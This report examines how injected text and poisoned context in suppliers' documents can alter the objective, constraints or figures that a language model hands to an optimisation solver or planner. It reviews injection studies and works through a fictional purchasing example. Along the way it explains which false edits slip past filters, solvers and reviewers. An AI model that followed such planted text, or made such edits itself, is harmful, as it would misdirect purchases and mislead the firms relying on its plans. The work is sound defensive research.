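# How injected text and poisoned context can change the objective a language model gives to a planner or solver

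## How a language model hands an objective to a solver, and where an attacker's text gets in

A solver is a program that takes a problem in an exact notation and returns the best answer or, for some problems, any valid one. Firms use solvers to plan production, run supply chains and set prices. A planner is a solver whose answer is a sequence of actions, such as a robot's moves. Solvers cannot work from ordinary prose, so many systems use a language model to turn a request and its accompanying documents into a formal problem for the solver. An attacker who can write part of those documents may be able to change the formal problem, so that the solver returns a correct solution to a different problem from the one the user posed.

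### From prose to a solved problem

The process runs in five steps.

1. A user makes a request, and the system gathers material that bears on it: uploaded files, search results, database records, notes from earlier sessions.
2. A language model turns this text into formal statements. This step is extraction.
3. The output of extraction is a specification. For an optimisation problem it contains an objective to maximise or minimise and the constraints that any answer must meet. For a planner it contains a starting state and a goal.
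4. The solver searches for an answer that satisfies the specification.
5. A person, a program or a robot acts on the answer.

The specification is the solver's only input, so the solver cannot detect in the fourth step anything the language model left out, added or got wrong in the second.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, built an early system of this kind for planning. They gave GPT-4 an English description of a task, together with one worked example that paired a simpler description with its formal version. GPT-4 then wrote a file listing the objects, the starting state and the goal. A human expert had already written a second file listing the robot's possible actions and the conditions for each. A standard planner used the two files to find a plan, which GPT-4 translated back into English. On block-stacking tasks, this produced an optimal plan 90% of the time, compared with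 15% when GPT-4 planned by itself from a similar example. On a task about storing crates, the figures were 85% and 0%. Without the worked example, the system's success rate was zero in all seven kinds of task that Liu and colleagues tried.

They used a planner because language models planned badly, and that reason has weakened. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, found a way of prompting models that beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without outside help. A planner still offers guarantees. Most classical planners are sound, meaning any plan they return obeys the rules in the files, and complete, meaning they find a plan if one exists. Many also find the shortest plan, given enough time.

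*NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the manual work that extraction replaces in optimisation. Someone who knows the business describes the problem, and a specialist identifies the quantities to decide, the objective and the constraints, then rewrites them in a language that solvers accept. The competition, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, asked teams to automate this for 1,101 short word problems. One task was to label the important phrases, and the other was to generate the formal problem from the labelled text. The winning team on the second task scored 0.899 on a measure of how many objective and constraint statements were correct. The organisers later tried ChatGPT, which had no training on the competition's data and no labels to work from, and it scored 0.927. The word problems are still used as a benchmark, for instance in *Large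 Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025).

### Four notations

The specifications in the later cases use four notations, or close relatives of them.

| Notation | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programme (LP) | maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | The best answer is x = 3, y = 1, worth 11 |
| Mixed-integer linear programme (MILP) | maximise x, subject to 2x ≤ 5, x a whole number | The best answer is 2; without the whole-number rule it would be 2.5 |
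| Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) | (:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5))) | Finish with block 1 on block 2 and block 3 on block 5 |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | G ¬in_lab ∧ F at_dock | Always stay out of the lab, and eventually reach the dock |

In a linear programme the objective and every constraint are sums of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number called a coefficient. A mixed-integer programme also requires some variables to take whole values, which suits decisions about things that can't be split, such as trucks or machines. PDDL divides a problem, as Liu and colleagues did, into a domain file with the possible actions and a problem file with the particular task. Linear temporal logic expresses rules about the order of events, with G for "always" and F for "eventually".

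### What the attacker can do

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input to make the model depart from its user's task. The survey *SoK* (2026) divides the input into three parts: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and data such as retrieved documents or tool outputs. An injection is direct when the attacker's text is in the user's message and indirect when it is in the data. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls the indirect form "agent hijacking". Jailbreaking is different because the person who jailbreaks a model is typically its own user, trying to get prohibited content (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*), whereas the user is the victim of an indirect injection.

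A language model is vulnerable to injected text because the software joins the instructions, the request and the documents into one sequence of tokens before the model processes them. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the architecture separates the parts, and the model runs the same computation on the attacker's words as on the user's.

Poisoned context is a wider term that covers any false or misleading material the model reads, whether or not it includes an instruction. For example, an invented price in a supplier's catalogue is poisoned context even though it contains no instruction.

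*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) argues that authority, not wording, should determine whether a text counts as an injection or just a false statement. In one of its cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record supports $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the figure at $1,074.99. The paper counts the buyer's evidence as an injection, however politely it is phrased, because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, since the buyer is the proper source for it. This distinction suits extraction well, because a specification has to take prices, capacities and deadlines from other people's documents, and a rule against using outside text would exclude them.

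Unless a test departs from this assumption, this report assumes that the attacker can write some of the text the model reads but cannot tamper with the model, the solver or the user's own request. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their attackers are vendors, buyers, sellers or outside contributors to a code repository, who plant text in advance in places they normally control and cannot watch the agent work.

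Such an attacker can insert text most obviously through uploaded documents, such as a supplier's quotation, but also through tool outputs, such as a web page, an email or a database field. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) class tool outputs as untrusted but retrieved reference material as partly trusted, because most research assumes the reference store is clean. That assumption is questionable when the store holds worked examples. Adding a single example raised LLM+P's success rate on block-stacking from zero to 90%, so someone who could alter the examples could probably strongly influence the output. Liu and colleagues used examples from a trusted source, but a system that fetches them from a shared library may not.

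An attacker's text can also arrive more slowly through memory, when text from one session comes back in a later one. It can arrive through images too. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which some agents worked from screenshots, and the attack text could be in a sidebar or an advertisement. A robot that reads signs through its camera takes in text in much the same way, and an attacker could easily print a sign for it to read.

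### Objective, constraint and data edits

Once the attacker's text reaches extraction, it can cause three kinds of edit. An objective edit changes what a solver maximises or minimises, or the goal a planner is given. A constraint edit changes what the solver may do. A data edit changes the numbers or facts that go into the objective or the constraints.

Liu and colleagues asked a home robot to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away an empty soup can from the side table. GPT-4 wrote a file with the distances between places, the positions of the two objects, the two goals and an instruction to minimise total cost. The planner found a route with a total cost of 22, while GPT-4 on its own proposed one with a total cost of 31. Changing the can's destination from the bin to the pantry would be an objective edit. Overstating the distance to the side table would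 be a data edit, and could make the longer route appear to have the lower cost. Letting the robot carry two objects at once would be a constraint edit, but that would be hard to achieve here because a human expert, not GPT-4, wrote the rules for actions. Optimisation tools usually lack that protection because the model writes the constraints too.

Models also make these changes by accident. Ramamonjison and colleagues list ChatGPT's common errors, starting with the most frequent: wrong coefficients in constraints, constraints that do not belong, reversed constraints, extra variables, missing constraints, and wrong coefficients in the objective. A reviewer who finds a reversed constraint therefore cannot tell from the specification alone whether the model made a mistake or someone planted it.

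Zhang and colleagues come closest to comparing the three kinds of edit. They built 90 cases in office, software and marketplace settings, and within each case they varied what the planted text was about while keeping the harmful outcome the same. They tested five models, first with no defence and then with a filter that removed suspected injections before the agent read them. Their agents chose actions directly instead of calling a solver, so the tests match the three kinds of edit only loosely.

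| Target of the planted text | Nearest kind of edit | Success with no defence | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | Objective | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Constraint | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The actions available | Constraint | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The consequences of an action | Data | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The meaning of an observed value | Data | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state of affairs | Data | 18.6% | 12.1% |

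Without a defence, the kinds of attack do not differ greatly. The filter stopped most attempts to set a new objective but let through about two thirds of the successful attacks that misstated the current facts. It works by spotting text that tries to steer the agent away from its task, which a false fact about the task does not appear to do.

Attacks also succeed in document processing. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), five models turned synthetic industrial documents, including supplier quotations and safety data sheets, into structured records. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, an average raised considerably by three small open models that each failed more than 80% of the time. The two stronger models were more vulnerable to attempts to replace a true value with a false one than to attempts to override their instructions. Replacing values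 worked 45% of the time on a Claude Sonnet model and every time on GPT-4o, while overriding instructions never worked on Claude and worked 30% of the time on GPT-4o. Structured records are not yet specifications, but they can supply a specification's numbers.

### Faithful to the text and faithful to the user

Under attack, a specification can be accurate in two senses. It is faithful to the text if it matches the model's input, including any part that an attacker wrote, and faithful to the user if it matches what the authorised user wanted.

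When nobody has tampered with the input, an extraction that matches the input usually serves the user too, and one with an error such as a wrong coefficient does neither. With injected text, an extraction can match the input and still fail the user. Suppose a system settled the refund dispute by writing a small formal problem that fixed the refund at $1,074.99. Someone comparing the problem with the file would find that figure in the buyer's evidence, so the extraction would look accurate. It would still be wrong for the user, who had named another record as the source. To serve the user here, the model has to leave part of what it read out of the problem.

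A check that compares the specification with the input tests whether the specification is faithful to the text, so it may pass a specification that includes an attacker's changes. The solver's guarantee is narrower still, since it concerns only the specification. Any plan that a sound planner returns will reach the goal in the file, even if an attacker put that goal there.

The result can be a wrong specification that the solver accepts and solves without reporting an error. Accidental errors are sometimes easier to notice. Most of the failures that Liu and colleagues saw came from faulty problem files, such as one that left floor tiles unconnected. These files made the task unsolvable, so the planner returned no plan. An attacker who wants a particular outcome has good reason to keep the problem solvable, because the planner has to return a plan for the attack to work.

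### How this differs from hijacking an answer or a tool call

Most research on prompt injection has looked at attacks whose results are easier to notice. If an injected sentence changes a summary, the user may find the summary odd. If it makes an email assistant write to a stranger, the log contains a call unrelated to the task, and a rule about permitted calls can block it.

Attacks that change the content of a legitimate action are harder to catch than attacks that switch the tool. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Two defences that supervise the agent's actions cut the success rate of tool-switching attacks to nearly zero. They gave little protection when the attack altered a value passed to the right tool, sent the agent down the wrong branch of an if-else condition, or corrupted a calculation such as finding a minimum. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small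 model, but Zhang and colleagues found much the same with newer ones. In their tests, two defences that check tool calls against a policy or plan blocked at most 9.7% of the corrupted calls, because the agent was using a tool that the task required.

A solver makes the problem worse in two ways. First, a small change to one coefficient can shift every quantity in a purchasing plan, even though each order is still of a kind the user expected. Second, using a solver removes the usual reason to doubt the result. People have learned to distrust a language model's arithmetic, but an optimal solution from a commercial solver normally deserves trust, and nobody can tell by looking whether a schedule with several hundred entries serves the right objective.

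### How often injection still succeeds

Dziemian and colleagues report a large public competition that tested this. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models from late 2025, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3%. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace, so further attempts kept working even against the stronger models.

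Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. But an attack that works can be reused. The 44 attacks in their test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. The competition has continued, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

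Other tests found higher or lower success rates, depending on the models and the attacks. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and stronger models were not consistently harder to attack. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Hofer and colleagues used an automated search to write injections, which succeeded about 5% of the time against GPT-5 and 45.2% of the time against a small open model. All of these tests involved agents that carry out actions themselves, so they indicate how often planted text changes a model's behaviour, and only indirectly how often it would change a specification.

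Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and tested a selection of the defences. None of these combined strong protection with low delay and an agent that could still do its job. Of the 41 defence papers, 34 had no way to handle tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way. Extraction is such a task, so designs that keep untrusted text away from the part that sets the objective have to solve this problem.

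In June 2026 the developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 public attempts at injection, and wrote that the leading laboratories' training against injection does seem to make attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

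## A purchasing plan changed by one added sentence

The purchasing problem in this section is fictional and small enough to check by hand. It shows how one false statement in a supplier's quotation can move a large share of an order.

A firm needs 1,000 tonnes of a material. Supplier A charges $50 a tonne and supplier B charges $52, and each can supply up to 800 tonnes. The firm never buys more than 60% of an order from one supplier, so that it can keep working if that supplier fails. An employee uploads the two quotations and the purchasing policy and asks for the cheapest plan. With a and b standing for the tonnes bought from A and B, the language model should extract this linear programme:

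- minimise 50a + 52b
- subject to a + b = 1,000 (the amount needed)
- a ≤ 800 and b ≤ 800 (what each supplier can deliver)
- a ≤ 600 and b ≤ 600 (the 60% rule)
- a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

A is cheaper, so the best plan buys as much from A as the 60% rule allows. That means 600 tonnes from A and 400 from B, at a cost of $30,000 + $20,800 = $50,800.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tests agents on a similar task, in which an agent chooses a supplier for a purchase order. The agent extracts each supplier's unit price, shipping charge and delivery time from a set of documents, then computes the cost as quantity times unit price plus shipping. In one document, a supplier recommends allowing 13 days for delivery, but the prompt specifies that such a recommendation does not determine the buyer's requirement. If the buyer's real limit were 10 days, an agent that adopted the supplier's figure could choose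 a supplier that delivers too late.

### What the sentence changes

Suppose B adds a sentence to its quotation, falsely claiming that A now charges a $3 surcharge per tonne. The model accepts the claim and writes 53 instead of 50 as the coefficient of a. This is a data edit. Although it contains no instruction, it is also an injection by the authority test of Zhang and colleagues, because B has authority only over its own price.

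B now appears to be the cheaper supplier, so the solver returns a plan to buy 400 tonnes from A and 600 from B. B's revenue rises by 50%, from $20,800 to $31,200. The firm pays A's real price, so its true cost is $20,000 + $31,200 = $51,200, only $400 more than before. This is the most expensive split the firm's rules permit, and it costs less than 1% more than the cheapest.

The loss is only $400 because the prices differ by $2 a tonne and only 200 tonnes moved between suppliers. When two suppliers' prices are close, a small lie is enough to reverse their ranking, which makes the attack easier to carry out. The firm also loses little on each tonne, so the attack is harder to see in the accounts.

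B could get the same result by editing the objective. If its text persuaded the model that the firm wanted to penalise A by $3 a tonne for unreliable deliveries, the objective would again be 53a + 52b. Both attacks give the solver the same problem, so nobody could tell from the formula alone which one had happened.

Injected text can also remove a constraint. Suppose a document states that the 60% rule does not apply to this order, and the model leaves the rule out. At the true prices, the solver then buys 800 tonnes from A and 200 from B for $50,400. The corrupted plan costs $400 less than the correct one, so it looks like an improvement. A might want this edit, since its revenue would rise from $30,000 to $40,000. B would not want it on its own, because B's revenue would halve to $10,400.

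With both edits, the firm buys 800 tonnes from B and 200 from A. B's revenue doubles to $41,600, and the firm depends on B for 80% of its supply.

| Case | Tonnes from A | Tonnes from B | Total the solver reports | True cost | B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 600 | 400 | $50,800 | $50,800 | $20,800 |
| False surcharge | 400 | 600 | $52,400 | $51,200 | $31,200 |
| 60% rule lost | 800 | 200 | $50,400 | $50,400 | $10,400 |
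| Both | 200 | 800 | $52,200 | $51,600 | $41,600 |

In the two cases with a false surcharge, the firm pays less than the solver's total because A's invoice doesn't include the surcharge. After the first attack, the purchase comes in $1,200 under budget. A buyer could tell from A's invoice that something had gone wrong, but few people investigate a bill that is lower than expected.

### Why the plan jumps

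The plan changes abruptly because the best answer to a linear programme lies at a corner of the feasible region, the set of all plans that meet the constraints. If several plans tie for best, at least one is at a corner. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Linear Programming Sensitivity Analysis* (2006) describes such a corner as the point where a particular set of constraints holds exactly. As prices change, the optimum stays at one corner for a while and then moves to another.

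In the purchasing problem this takes only a line of algebra. The firm buys 1,000 tonnes in total, so b = 1,000 − a, and the 60% rule keeps a between 400 and 600. If the surcharge on A is s, the total cost is

(50 + s)a + 52(1,000 − a) = 52,000 + (s − 2)a.

When s is below 2, each extra tonne from A lowers the cost, so the solver sets a = 600. When s is above 2, each extra tonne from A raises it, so the solver sets a = 400. At exactly 2, every split between the two costs the same.

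The reported total has no such jump. It is 50,800 + 600s below the threshold and 51,200 + 400s above it, and both formulas give $52,000 when s is 2. Raising the surcharge from $1.99 to $2.01 moves 200 tonnes from A to B but changes the total by only $10, from $51,994 to $52,004. Someone watching the total would miss the change in the plan.

The same thing happens in linear programmes of any size. ZIB's *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs* sets out the standard theorem that the lowest cost is the smallest of the costs at a finite number of corners, and that wherever a single plan is best, total cost rises with a price at a rate equal to the quantity bought at that price. In the example, this rate falls from 600 to 400 at the threshold.

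Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* that an individual decision in a linear programme can change discontinuously, even though the optimal value is a continuous function of the costs. In their two-variable example, changing a parameter from −7.1 to −7 drops the smallest optimal value of one variable from 3 to 0, while the optimal cost moves only from −0.1 to 0.

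They also prove that the discontinuity disappears if one considers all plans within a small margin of the best. A tool that listed every plan within 1% of the lowest cost would show the firm a range of 400 to 600 tonnes from A, both before and after B's false statement. The buyer would see that price gives little reason to choose one supplier over the other. However, a solver normally returns just one plan. The guarantee also applies to changes in costs, and jumps can remain even with a margin when the uncertain number multiplies a variable inside a constraint, such as the yield from a tonne of material.

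Users can also ask how far a price could move before the plan changed. *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix* (2024) describes this calculation as a strength of linear programming. For the correct plan, A's price could rise to $52. For the corrupted plan, the calculation would show that buying more from B makes sense only if A's price is at least $52. A reviewer would then know which number to check, but would not know from the calculation that it was false.

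### A variant with a fixed fee

When a plan includes whole-number decisions, a small change can remove a supplier altogether. Suppose a third supplier, C, charges $49 a tonne plus a one-time fee of $1,000 to open an account. C can also deliver 800 tonnes, and the 60% rule applies to it too. Let c be the tonnes bought from C, and y be 1 if the firm opens the account and 0 otherwise. The objective becomes 50a + 52b + 49c + 1,000y, and the constraint c ≤ 600y prevents the firm from buying from C without paying the fee. Because y must be 0 or 1, this is a mixed-integer linear programme.

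The best plan is now 600 tonnes from C, 400 from A and none from B, which costs $29,400 + $20,000 + $1,000 = $50,400. Without C, the best plan is the original one at $50,800, so C is worth using if its fee is below $1,400.

If B's quotation now includes a false statement that C's fee is $1,500, using C appears to cost $50,900. The solver leaves C out and returns the original plan, in which B sells 400 tonnes for $20,800. The firm loses $400. This time even the total is accurate, and because the firm never opens the account with C, no invoice will show the real fee.

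Requiring whole numbers can also make the optimal value itself jump when a limit changes. In the whole-number example from the table of notations, the best x stays at 2 as the limit on 2x rises from 5 to just under 6, then becomes 3 when the limit reaches 6.

### Why a lost constraint looks like a saving

Removing a constraint can never make the optimum worse, because every plan that met the old constraints still meets the remaining ones, and new plans may become possible. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses this fact to test software. If the reported optimum gets worse after a constraint is deleted, the program has an error.

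The same fact helps an attacker hide the change. A user who compares the corrupted plan with last month's, or with a colleague's, finds that it costs the same or less, which is what a firm hopes for from an optimisation tool. The $400 saving from dropping the 60% rule is visible immediately, but the losses from depending on one supplier appear only if that supplier fails.

Li and Hai give a larger example with fixed fees. A bakery chain must decide which of three depots to operate and how to deliver 370 crates to four shops. The correct plan operates two depots, Brook and Carle, and costs $2,760 a week. They then deleted the constraint that allows Brook to ship only if the chain operates it, and the reported optimum fell to $2,150. The $610 difference is Brook's weekly operating cost, which the new total left out even though the plan still shipped crates from Brook. Reversing the direction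 of the constraint had the same effect, and their tests flagged neither error.

Extraction errors can produce the same kind of fault by accident. In *OptiLoop* (2026), a system for generating optimisation agents, the failures that remained after checking and repair included missing constraints and constraints applied at the wrong level. Models with such errors often still ran and had a solution, but the result was distorted. A missing constraint is also hard to find afterwards because it leaves no line to inspect. Li and Hai's tests detected none of the deleted constraints when they had only the generated model to work from.

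### What happens to a consideration the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a more general result about incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the optimiser's objective covers only some of them. They prove in their first theorem that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

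To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective does cover, and get a higher score, so the state was not final. The proof assumes that the objective is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute it covers. It also assumes that the limit on resources is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, covered or not, so that having more of one eventually means having less of another.

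The purchasing problem without its 60% rule fits this description. The firm cares about saving money and about having a second supplier, and each tonne it buys from B instead of A reduces its savings by $2. Without the rule, the objective covers only the savings, so the solver cuts B's share to the minimum. B still supplies 200 tonnes because A can deliver only 800, but it would get none if A could deliver the whole order.

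A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility (a measure of how good the outcome is for them) below any given level. The person's utility must be continuous and increase with every attribute, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good must also be compact (here, bounded and including its own edges). Roughly, a large enough move in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds, for example, when extra units of each attribute add less and less utility relative to the resources they use, given some further technical assumptions.

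The paper illustrates the theorem with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only two of these. Overall utility rises at first and later falls below its starting level, whichever two the designers choose.

The purchasing problem does not meet the conditions for unlimited loss, because A's capacity stops B's share from falling below 200 tonnes. The first theorem therefore predicts the direction of the damage here but not its size, which depends on the limits that remain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people leave things out because listing everything they value is too hard, whereas an attacker can choose which consideration to remove and will pick one whose removal is profitable.

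Their paper offers two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes at their present values, which for the firm could mean rejecting any plan that changes the suppliers' shares much from the previous order. They concede that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is to let the person revise the objective repeatedly as results come in. Their guarantee for this remedy holds only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. A purchasing solver goes straight to the extreme plan, so the firm has to catch the mistake before sending the orders.

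### When the solver does not amplify the change

Many false statements don't change the plan. If B invents a surcharge of $1.50, A remains cheaper and the solver still buys 600 tonnes from it. The reported total rises to $51,700, but the firm pays $50,800 and B gains nothing. The plan also stays the same if a false surcharge applies equally to both suppliers or raises both prices by the same percentage. Li and Hai prove more generally that multiplying the whole objective by a positive number never changes which decisions are best.

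Edits to a slack constraint, one that the best plan does not reach, are also harmless. The limit of 800 tonnes on A is slack because the 60% rule stops the plan at 600. If B's quotation understates A's capacity as 700 tonnes, the plan stays the same. A false limit below 600 changes the plan, but gradually. A claimed capacity of 500 gives each supplier 500 tonnes, at a true cost of $51,000.

Slack constraints can also hide errors. If the model left out both limits of 800, the solver would still return the correct plan and the correct total of $50,800. The fault would appear only when the firm placed a larger order. For 1,500 tonnes, the 60% rule allows 900 from one supplier, so the solver would assign 900 tonnes to A, which can deliver only 800. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct. *OptArgus* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in generated optimisation models,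 takes the same view.

An attacker who exaggerates too much may make the problem impossible to solve. If B's quotation puts A's capacity at 300 tonnes, the firm can buy at most 300 tonnes from A and, under the 60% rule, 600 from B. The total is 900 tonnes, less than the required 1,000, so the solver reports that no plan exists and someone has to investigate.

A claim of exactly 400 tonnes avoids this. It gives B the same 600 tonnes as the false surcharge did, and the reported total of $51,200 matches what the firm will pay. But choosing that number takes some knowledge of the firm's rules. The surcharge needs less precision, since any figure above $2 produces the same plan, though a very large one would stand out in the total. A surcharge of $30, for example, would bring the total to $63,200.

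### Why the user sees little

The employee who asked for the cheapest plan receives a status, a total and two quantities. The status is "optimal", which is true of the problem the solver received. The total is $52,400, about 3% above the correct figure. Material prices often vary by that much. The quantities add up to 1,000 tonnes and obey the 60% rule. The only sign of the attack is the number 53 in a formula the employee may never look at.

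The solver adds to this appearance by making the rest of the plan consistent with the false number. A language model that chose a supplier directly, under the influence of injected text, might exceed a limit, give reasons that did not match its figures, or favour the attacker to an extreme degree. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents buy from businesses, sellers could put manipulative text in their descriptions. With some models, prompt injections often redirected all payments to the manipulative seller, which a buyer could notice fairly easily. The solver, by contrast, keeps to every constraint that remains after extraction, so B's extra sales stay within the range that the firm considers normal.

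Reviewing the orders may not help much either. *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket supply chains, shows draft purchase orders to a person for approval. In the fictional case, the draft order to B would list 600 tonnes at $52, which is B's real price. The false surcharge concerns A, so a reviewer looking only at B's order would find nothing wrong.

Automated reviewers have similar difficulty. According to *Opt-Verifier* (2026), language models can find errors in the code that calls a solver but hardly any in the optimisation model itself. In its example, GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, missed a basic set of constraints in a network problem until a prompt told it to consider which standard type of problem it was solving. Newer models are better at mathematics, but B's false surcharge involves no mathematical error.

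Models are also less likely to recognise a false fact as manipulation. Zhang and colleagues examined cases in which two models resisted planted text. When the text tried to set the objective, GLM-5 explicitly identified it as manipulation in 37.5% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 69.2%. The rates were lowest for text that misstated the current facts or the meaning of an observed value. A false surcharge is a misstated fact, and their filter also tended to miss this kind of text.

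With only two suppliers, an experienced buyer would probably remember that A is cheaper and question the plan. A buyer is less likely to catch the error in a larger problem. In a plan with many dependent steps, one false premise can also affect every step that follows.

An attack on extraction also leaves better evidence than an attack on a prose answer. The number 53 remains in the specification, and A's own quotation gives $50, so anyone who compares the two will find the discrepancy. The comparison must be with A's quotation alone, because the two quotations taken together support a price of $53.

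## Optimisation modelling tools: errors the solver does not report, and tests that find some of them

In the purchasing example, a language model wrote the linear programme directly from three documents. Real modelling tools add more steps around the language model, mainly to get the code to run. A solver will report code that crashes or a problem with no solution, but not a wrong price or a missing rule. Researchers have recently built tests that catch a good share of these errors when they are accidental. The tests are much weaker against an attacker, because their standard of correctness comes from the same text that the attacker has altered.

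### How the tools write a model

Madeleine Udell's slides *OptiMUS* describe asking ChatGPT for solver code as easy but unreliable, and unsuited to large problems. OptiMUS, which Udell helped to develop at Stanford, instead divides the work into steps. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes its successive versions. The first worked out the structure of the problem, wrote code, ran it and used any error messages to correct it. The second added a graph of the dependencies among variables, constraints and parameters, and the third added a pool of known problem structures. OptiMUS expects a complete problem description, so outside text enters whenever the user copies part of that description from someone else's document.

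*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) describes OptiGuide, which answers questions about a supply-chain model that specialists have already written. The tool puts the user's question into a prompt with worked examples, and a language model writes code to answer it. A safeguard checks that the code is valid, a solver or database runs it, and the language model turns the resulting log into an answer. Because the code only modifies or queries a fixed formulation, OptiGuide has some of the protection that LLM+P had from its expert-written file of actions. An attacker could still try to alter the worked examples or any text field that ends up in the log.

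ORPilot is for firms that can't fully describe their problem and keep their data in spreadsheets. Its interview agent asks one question at a time, then summarises the objective, decisions, constraints and parameters for the user to correct. Another agent tells the user which data files to supply. A third writes a script to calculate anything missing, such as the distances between depots when the user has only coordinates. ORPilot then writes the solver code and, if the solver reports an error, sends the error back to the language model for another attempt. Finally, a reporting agent explains the plan in plain English.

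ORPilot's agents read the data files by writing code, so the whole files do not go into the prompt. This should make it harder for an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet cell to reach the language model, but it doesn't stop a false price in the same cell from reaching the solver. The user approves the summary before supplying the data, so the summary can't reveal a false price.

A tool can also look up solved examples that resemble the new problem. Roy (2025), in *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process*, used a language model to invent 500 problems and write their solver scripts. For each new problem, the tool fetched the most similar examples and put them in the prompt. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 40% to 72% on the NL4Opt word problems and from 32% to 56% on a harder set.

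Roy checked that the scripts ran, but no expert confirmed that they were correct. An example with a missing constraint would pass this check, and the tool might copy the omission into every similar problem. *Opt-Verifier* also shows the model related formulations, but these are standard textbook types, such as the maximum flow problem. An outsider would probably find them harder to alter.

| Tool | What the language model writes | Where outside text can enter |
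|---|---|---|
| OptiMUS | The formulation and the code | The problem description |
| OptiGuide | Code that changes or queries a fixed formulation | The question, the worked examples, the log |
| ORPilot | The summary, the data scripts and the solver code | The user's answers, the data files, error messages |
| Roy's retrieval tool | The solver code | The problem description, the retrieved examples |

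Firms already give language models large amounts of text that suppliers helped to write. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a carmaker that used language models to review thousands of supplier contracts. The models found price reductions in the contracts that the buyers had never claimed, which saved millions of dollars. The review did not involve a solver, but a purchasing tool that took its prices from those contracts would depend on the same text.

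The user may not be able to see the attacker's sentence. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) studies Office files that open normally but give the language model a different value from the one shown on screen. The attacker uses only features that the file standard allows and needs no access to the application. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) covers the same kind of attack in PDFs and lists invoices and contracts among the possible routes. Most of the strings it plants are false claims that contain no instructions. In the purchasing example, an employee could open B's quotation, read every line and find no surcharge.

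### No direct experiment, and the nearest evidence

No published experiment seems to have measured how often text planted in the input of one of these tools changes the linear programme. Three studies come close, each in a different way.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, attacked the last step, in which a language model tells the user what the solver found. They assumed that extraction was correct and that a separate program had verified the solver's yes-or-no verdict. They then tested five open models by planting text in the material that the reporting model read. This text could lead the models to state the opposite of the verified result. The most troubling replies repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a monitor that compared only the verdicts would have passed them.

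One of the most effective attacks was a planted note that contained no command. A warning in the system prompt cut the success rate a good deal, but attacks written to counter the warning partly restored it. Huang and Deng recommend having ordinary code compute the conclusion from the verdict. A purchasing tool could easily do something similar by printing the solver's quantities directly, but this would protect only the report and would not correct a plan that was already wrong because of an extraction error.

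Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, studied the extraction step without a solver. They work at the job site Indeed, where language models turn résumés into structured features. They present real résumés containing text meant to make the model overstate the applicant's qualifications, so people who would gain from a wrong extraction are already trying to cause one.

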